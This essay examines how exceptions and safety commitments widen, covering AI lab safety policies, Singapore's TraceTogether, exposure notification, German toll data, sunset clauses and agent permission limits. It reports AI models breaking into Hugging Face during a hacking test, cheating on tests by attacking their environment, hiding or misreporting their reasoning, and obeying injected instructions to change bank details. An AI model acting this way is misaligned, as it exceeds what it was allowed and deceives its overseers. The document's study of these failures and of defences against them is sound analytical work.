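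Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met even this narrower threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a report published a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they leave room for dispute over the policy's duties for "highly capable" models, which apply to models that cross the threshold.

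### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework (PF) barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The 2025 version permits release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't state how much assurance was needed, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". But it described the new version as much better on the dangers of misaligned models used inside the company.

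OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Under the old version, a model could be rated Critical in this category if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that society's need to respond to persuasive AI does not "get OpenAI off the hook". OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than medium for persuasion, so there is no sign that it dropped the category to release a model the old rules would have blocked.

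### How OpenAI released Astra in stages

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

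By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer it ran on. But OpenAI now judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access "in the coming days".

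OpenAI planned to release the strongest cyber abilities on a separate schedule, first to a small group of testers and then more widely for defensive work through its Daybreak Blue programme. It acknowledged that restricting access would also stop some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's evidence for the general release was mostly its own testing. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent got past the model, and OpenAI relied on further filters to catch them. In other tests, the researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and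 Astra never did.

The improvement is large, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. OpenAI also did not publish a comparable test for moving the strongest cyber abilities from the first group to the next. It decided by itself that the safeguards were good enough, and announced this 25 days after it first said the model might be Critical.

The release was not function creep. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, and the company announced each stage in advance and did not justify the release by pointing to a competitor.

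### Models that stay inside the company

A release rule takes effect when a company gives outsiders access, but staff may use a model for months before that. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the safeguards on a model at the ASL-3 level had to withstand intensive attempts to break them before general release. Access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users". Some exception was necessary because people have to use a model to test it, but "internal use" also covers having the model write the company's code every day.

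Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports to cover an internal model if the company decides that the model poses significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. This includes any model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic decides this between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, so the model may already be in use when the public learns about its risks. The August 2026 *Risk Report* also describes a review before internal deployment.

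A 2026 incident at OpenAI showed why internal models need their own rules. During a test of its hacking skills, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which the model lacked, would probably have prevented the break-in.

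*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

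An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The anonymous sources may not be typical of the staff, but neither spokesperson disputed that the strongest models are hard to control.

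The companies and outside researchers have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent misuse by customers but would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It would also leave the most capable models with the people who have the strongest commercial reasons to use them, and would make outside scrutiny harder.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the training it covers (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*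 (2026)). In the same post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Rewriting the rules as a model nears the top threshold invites suspicion, but OpenAI still rated Astra Critical under the old definition, and the measures it announced were stricter.

By November, OpenAI had agreed to let four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from within the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

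Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over a competitor. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had released Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, so it was too early to know how much the pause would harm the company.

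In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He wrote that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. The delays support Amodei's claim that the company will give up some of its lead, but they do not resolve the complaint that six weeks may be far too little.

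Anthropic's policy did not require these pauses. The company says it may pause whenever it sees fit, which means it can also decide when to resume.

### The working test

The February 2026 rewrite was an open revision, in which Anthropic stated the old commitment, explained that it was abandoning it and published its reasons. The company had set the limit and was entitled to change it, although people who had relied on the promise had no say. The smaller edits are harder to judge. Anthropic listed them publicly, but a reader would need to compare several versions to see how the security standard or the research threshold had changed. Most of these edits are closer to safeguard rollback than to function creep.

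Most internal use of unreleased models doesn't count as function creep, because the companies set few limits on what their own staff could do with them. Anthropic has now set one. According to Lotz, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The rule is experimental, but it would still be function creep if researchers regularly began such work on the third day and nobody announced a change.

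## What keeps an exception narrow

Anthropic could enforce its 14-day wait by reminding researchers of it, or by keeping the new model out of their projects until the fifteenth day. A researcher in a hurry can ignore a reminder but can't use a model without access to it. Similarly, one contact tracing system from the Covid-19 pandemic relied mainly on a promise about how the government would use the data, while another gave the government very little data to misuse.

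### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's TraceTogether was a phone app and later also a wearable token. Each device used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been close by, encrypted the record and deleted it after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry collected the record and its contact tracers looked up the people on it. They could do this because users had registered a phone number and, by June 2020, an identity number.

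On 5 June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). But Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. The police used this power to seek TraceTogether data once, for a murder committed in May 2020. They got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app (Tan, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

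Mothership (2021), a news site, reported that in late October a member of the public asked the minister whether he was sure the police could not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the police could, and that they had already asked for it once. The cabinet then discussed whether to exempt the data. An MP filed a question on the subject in early December, and on 4 January 2021 a junior home affairs minister confirmed that the police could use the data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in the government had corrected the assurances for months.

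The government introduced an urgent bill on 1 February, and Parliament debated it the next day. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that the police could now use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, regardless of other laws. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The new law allowed more than the minister had promised in June but much less than the police had previously been entitled to. By the working test, this was open revision because ministers acknowledged the old assurance and asked Parliament to replace it, though Parliament had very little time to consider the change.

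*TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that only 1,155 people had asked to deregister from TraceTogether by 30 April 2021, when it had 4,923,054 users. This doesn't prove that the remaining users still trusted the programme, since people could also keep the app and switch off Bluetooth.

The government shut the system down in January 2024. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) states that the government had deleted all the personal contact data by 1 February, except data from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

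### How the Apple–Google system worked

Apple and Google announced their exposure notification system in April 2020. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* explains it with an example in which two strangers, Alice and Bob, have a long conversation. Their phones exchange random codes, which change every 10 to 20 minutes. A few days later, Bob tests positive and agrees to upload the keys to his codes from the past 14 days. Alice's phone regularly downloads the keys of everyone in the region who has tested positive, finds a match with a code it has stored, and warns her.

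Google and Apple's Exposure Notifications system does the matching on the phone, so the health authority never gets a list of the people a user met. The companies' *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) states that the authority can see the keys of people who agreed to share them. If the system warns a user about a contact, it also shares the day, length and signal strength of that contact, but not the other person's name. The companies gave access only to public health authorities and barred their apps from requesting location data. Hannon's *Exposure Notifications* (2020) reports that the system was running in more than 50 countries, states and regions by December 2020.

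The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private But It Wasn't* (2021) reported that Google's software on Android phones wrote contact tracing information to a system log that hundreds of preinstalled apps could read. AppCensus, the security firm that found the problem, said Google had dismissed its concerns until a journalist called, but Google said it had begun rolling out a fix several weeks earlier. In *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data*, AppCensus calls the leak an implementation error, not a flaw in the system's basic design.

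*A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (Hoepman, 2020) examines a more lasting weakness. Most of the system sits in the phone's operating system, not in an app. Users can delete an app, but Apple and Google control the operating system and can change it with an update. The companies had promised to switch the system off when it was no longer needed. American states did turn it off on iPhones after the public health emergency expired, according to Engadget's *Most states halt use of Google and Apple's COVID-19 exposure notification system*.

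### What the comparison can prove

Who could read the records mattered more than whether they were stored centrally or on the phone, which is the difference people often cite. TraceTogether also kept its records on the phone until someone tested positive, but Singapore's government could link the encrypted records to registered users. If a user deregistered, the government deleted the registration data, and nobody could then decrypt the records that other devices held of that user. A detective who seized a phone with the Apple–Google system would have found random codes with no names attached. Working out whom the owner had met would have required other people's phones or separate recordings of their codes.

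The comparison therefore shows that a design can remove most of what the police would gain, whatever the law allows them to demand. It can't show how much police use the design prevented, because Singapore's police made one request and got nothing useful, and no comparable count exists for the dozens of places that used the Apple–Google system. Those places also had different laws and police forces.

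A restrictive design works only where someone adopts it, and a government that wants the data can build its own system, as Singapore did. Singapore considered the Apple–Google system but decided against it because it did not suit local conditions, according to MFA's *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020). The government wanted its contact tracers to have names, whereas the Apple–Google system could only warn exposed users, who might not stay at home. Singapore credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half.

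### Closed lists and Germany's toll data

A closed list stops people from stretching a vague trigger such as "public safety" one case at a time. In the February debate, several MPs asked the government to add other crimes to Singapore's list, including molestation and offences against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve these crimes but refused because they were less serious than the listed ones. The list seems to have stayed the same until the system closed, although three years in a pandemic is a short test. Another MP asked why the law listed categories rather than exact offences. The question was fair because a category leaves some room for interpretation.

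Germany has tested a closed list of permitted uses for longer. Its motorway toll for lorries depends on a network that records vehicles across the country. According to a 2005 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the toll law allows the data to be used only for that law's purposes and forbids anyone to pass it on, use it or seize it under any other law. Singapore had no such ban in 2020, so a general police power overrode the minister's promise.

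Germany's parliament passed the toll law only on the condition that the data be used solely for billing, according to the civil liberties group Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. A federal interior minister later announced a bill to remove that condition. In June 2017, the justice ministers of the German states were still arguing about whether prosecutors should get the data. Herbert Mertin, who chaired their meeting, said politicians had sworn it would be used only for billing, according to the FDP's *Mautdaten* (2017).

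The ban appears to have kept toll data from the police, but other uses of the data have grown. A 2021 Bundestag bill covered using toll data for statistics and as evidence in proceedings over unpaid tolls. A 2023 Bundestag bill sought to allow the use of pseudonymised toll data, in which codes replace identifying details. In 2025 the government proposed a legal basis for collecting data through a phone app (Bundesrat, 2025). The summaries of these bills do not mention criminal investigations.

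The German ban makes function creep harder because anyone who wants to give the police toll data has to propose lifting a ban on exactly that, and opponents can quote the original promise. Parliament can still revise the law openly.

### An authoriser who does not want the data

Requiring independent approval stops the people who want an exception from judging their own need for it. The EU's rules on live face recognition require approval from a judge or an independent authority, whereas in San Francisco a police captain can approve live monitoring for the department's own investigation.

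There is little evidence on how much difference requiring a judge's approval makes. American judges rarely deny delayed-notice warrants, but nobody counts the weak requests that officers decide not to make. A judge also usually hears only from the investigators and has no way to learn what they left out.

Under Singapore's 2021 law, the police's Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request for data, which was not an independent review. The law added a second check by forbidding the agencies that held the data to release it for an offence outside the list. A data holder has less to gain from a search than a detective does, and can refuse without judging the whole investigation. This check depends on the holder seeing each request, which the towns that shared licence plate data through a nationwide network had given up.

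### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

A sunset clause requires those who want to keep a power to win a vote, so that it doesn't continue only because nobody gets round to ending it. This should also counter the advantage that Motsenok and colleagues measured for existing policies in Israel, though people in their experiments favoured an existing policy even when asked directly whether to extend it.

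Nobody seems to have calculated how often sunset clauses lead to a real review. The research consists mainly of case studies, and most of them describe routine renewal. Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, special questioning and detention powers with a three-year sunset clause. When the three years ended, Parliament re-enacted the powers with a ten-year sunset, although a parliamentary committee had recommended five, according to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016). In 2012 the official reviewer of these laws found that no scenario, "hypothetical or real", had shown a need for the detention power.

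Britain's Parliament has renewed powers without much evidence about how they worked. When it debated extending a system of restrictions on terrorism suspects in 2016, the MP Richard Arkless told the committee that he had expected an account of how effective the measures had been over five years, but "unfortunately we have not heard that". The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, which quotes him, concludes that Parliament has made little use of opportunities to review such powers. *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law* (Forcese, 2008) similarly complains that Canadian members of parliament lacked the time and resources to examine large security laws properly.

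In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) defends sunset clauses. He cites Section 702, an American foreign intelligence surveillance law that Congress must keep reauthorising, as a case where the deadline produced real deliberation. He also argues that a sunset clause would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorisation for military force, which Congress passed with no end date after the September 11 attacks. Nobody can test that claim, but the lack of an end date certainly gave Congress fewer occasions to reconsider the law.

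Singapore's Covid law allows a small comparison between powers with and without a fixed end date. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) set Part 7, which covered public health measures, to end in April 2022. Koh (2022), in *Opening Speech For Second Reading Of The COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, proposed one more year with no other changes, and Puthucheary (2023), in *Opening Speech by Dr Janil Puthucheary*, proposed the same again. The contact tracing powers had no fixed date and lasted until a minister decided that the country no longer needed them, in January 2024, about three months before Part 7's last extension was due to run out. The fixed date does not seem to have shortened Part 7 much, but it did make ministers explain themselves to Parliament each year.

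A sunset clause is likely to work better if renewal requires evidence. The law could end the power unless the agency publishes, at least three months before the renewal vote, how often it used the power, for what and with what results. It should also bar lawmakers from retroactively approving use that occurred after the power lapsed, as San Francisco's supervisors did.

### Published counts and audits of reasons

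Published counts make gradual growth visible. If Singapore's police had been required to publish each use of contact tracing data, the minister would have learned that his assurance was wrong without a question from the public. But a count has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The annual American reports showed that delayed-notice warrants had grown about fortyfold, and Congress left the power in place.

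Audits of logged reasons are meant to catch uses that a total count would hide. They fail if the reasons are uninformative, like the "investigation" entries in Flock's search logs, or if auditors see only the reports that departments choose to post, as in San Francisco in 2025. A case number is more useful than a free-text reason because an auditor can look up the case.

The size of the audit also matters. If 1 per cent of searches are improper and an auditor checks 200 at random, she should find about two, with a 13 per cent chance of finding none (0.99 to the power of 200). In San Francisco's plate data, improper searches made up 0.005 per cent of the total, so a random check of 200 would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any. Because random audits usually miss rare abuse, auditors also need to look for warning signs, such as a user who searches on behalf of other agencies.

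### Permissions that expire

Software can end an agent's permission without a vote, but most software does not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep their memory between tasks, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

Suppose a developer grants her agent five new standing permissions a week. If none expires, she will have 260 after a year and 520 after two. If each lasts 30 days, the number in force is the number granted per day times the number of days each lasts:

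5 ÷ 7 × 30 ≈ 21

The total stays at about 21 however long she uses the agent, which is about 92 per cent fewer than the 260 permissions she would have after a year without expiry. This works only if she lets most of them lapse. If she renews every one, she will still have 260 after a year and will answer almost nine renewal prompts a day.

A time limit is also a poor substitute for knowing when a task is over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission may outlast its task or expire halfway through. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that ties permissions to parts of a task. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, and requests the second when it needs it. A rule written in advance allows this, so Portico grants temporary access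 and withdraws it when the tests pass. The agent can't prolong its access by claiming that the work is unfinished, because Portico relies only on events it can verify, such as the result of tests it ran itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. When agents tried to reuse an old permission, the other version allowed it in 10 of 10 runs and Portico in none. This shows that revocation works, but not how often agents would misuse old permissions on their own. On 37 coding tasks, agents with Portico completed 87 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent for agents with a broader fixed list of permissions. Agents limited to a narrow starting set completed only 21 per cent, so temporary exceptions accounted for most of Portico's usefulness.

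An exception's expiry can't undo what an agent has already done under it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but does not retrieve information the agent has already sent.

### Limits outside the model

A developer can train a model to use less access, or can have other software enforce the limit regardless of the model's output. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) found that training reduced cases of excessive access by about seven percentage points on 400 tasks. They concluded that training could add to permission checks but not replace them.

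Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, used seL4 to limit each agent to the functions its task needed. seL4 is a very small operating system core with machine-checked security proofs, though the proofs do not cover the setup used in the test version. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 48 per cent of runs when the agent could call every function and in 7 per cent when it could call only the necessary ones. When a script took complete control of the agent, the limits still blocked 73 per cent of attacks.

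The remaining attacks used functions that the task needed. For example, an agent that must pay a bill needs the payment function, and an attacker can make it pay the wrong person. The limits also came from the benchmark's solutions to each task, so they fitted the tasks more closely than most real permissions would.

Alhindi also tested a team of agents that handled a company's invoices. One agent read emails and passed text to the others, and a hidden instruction led the team to change a supplier's bank details in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only a few fields, such as the invoice number and the total. The bank details never changed in another 40 runs. Like the Apple–Google system, this design worked because it never passed on the information that made the unwanted use possible.

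Someone still has to decide what each task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that traditional software has a developer who can write rules for this, while an agent may have only a user with no security training. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, have a language model propose short-lived permissions, which ordinary code checks before the agent acts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small model to predict the permissions a task needs from its description. Compared with giving the agent every permission, limits based on an employee's role removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding limits for each task removed 84.4 per cent, but 21 per cent of tasks then lacked a permission they needed. Noyan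 had decided beforehand that this share should be below 10 per cent for the system to be ready for use.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved actions on newer models that resisted every attack without help. The list added no measured security, and it reduced the number of completed tasks because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The test had only 20 cases per condition, so it doesn't show that current models are safe from such attacks, but it suggests that results from older models overstate the list's benefit.

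| Test | Security without the limit | Security with the limit | Tasks completed without the limit | Tasks completed with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi, functions limited to the task | 48% of attacks succeeded | 7% | 68% | 58% |
| Santos-Grueiro, permissions that end with the subtask | Old permission worked in 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 | 97% | 87% |
| *aiAuthZ*, strict list of approved actions | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0% | 100% | 80% |

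In Alhindi's test, the fall in completed tasks was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Other systems have done better on security. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with *Progent* (2025), which also checks an agent's actions against a policy, and no attack succeeded against either. With each system, the agent completed a little under 60 per cent of banking tasks while under attack.

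### A loose clause rewritten

Suppose an AI company's usage policy forbids customers from identifying people in video, but makes this exception: "We may permit trusted public-safety partners to use restricted features where appropriate safeguards are in place." The company could approve almost anything under it. The version below is for police forces searching for missing people.

| Part | Rewritten clause | Expansion it would stop |
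|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The police have an open case for a named missing person and credible evidence of danger to that person's life | Searches for thieves, protesters or visa overstayers |
| Who may invoke it | The force in charge of the case, through a named officer | Searches on behalf of another agency |
| What it allows | A search for that one person in video the force already holds lawfully | Watchlists, live monitoring and a database of everyone in the video |
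| How long it lasts | 72 hours, after which the software ends access; a renewal needs new evidence | A temporary search that becomes a standing permission |
| What record it leaves | The case number, officer, evidence and result of each search; quarterly public counts for each force | Growth that nobody outside notices |
| Who reviews it | An outside reviewer approves each use beforehand, or within 12 hours if the danger is immediate, and audits a sample each quarter | A sales team that approves its own customer's request |

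Two more sentences would block methods that companies have used to widen exceptions. "No other contract may widen this exception" would rule out private agreements like those in which Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules for governments. "An earlier approval is not a reason for a later one" would stop a single case from becoming a precedent.

The company could still rewrite the clause, so it should also promise to publish any change 30 days in advance, next to the original wording. Customers and the public could then see everything that has changed since the original, not just the latest edit. The reviewer would also depend on the police to provide honest evidence.

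### What strict limits cost

Enforcing strict limits takes staff time. If 300 police forces each made two requests a month under the rewritten clause, and each review took 45 minutes, the reviews would take 450 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. A company that hired only one reviewer would build up a backlog and then have a strong reason to approve requests in batches.

People also work around rules that block them too often. With Noyan's system, an agent doing 50 tasks a day would lack a necessary permission in about ten of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking for approval too often leads to approval fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too rarely leaves old permissions in force. Noyan's system can also log excessive permissions without blocking them, which would avoid interrupting people but would not prevent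 anything by itself.

Delay matters most in an emergency. Balakrishnan asked Parliament to imagine the parents of a kidnapped child who had found the child's TraceTogether token and begged the police to unlock it. He called it "untenable" to take a "purist ideological stance" and refuse to check the data, according to another Mothership (2021) report. Few people would want the police to wait a week for a committee then. But kidnapping is one of the seven categories in Singapore's law, so his example supports a closed list that includes kidnapping, not the general power the police had before.
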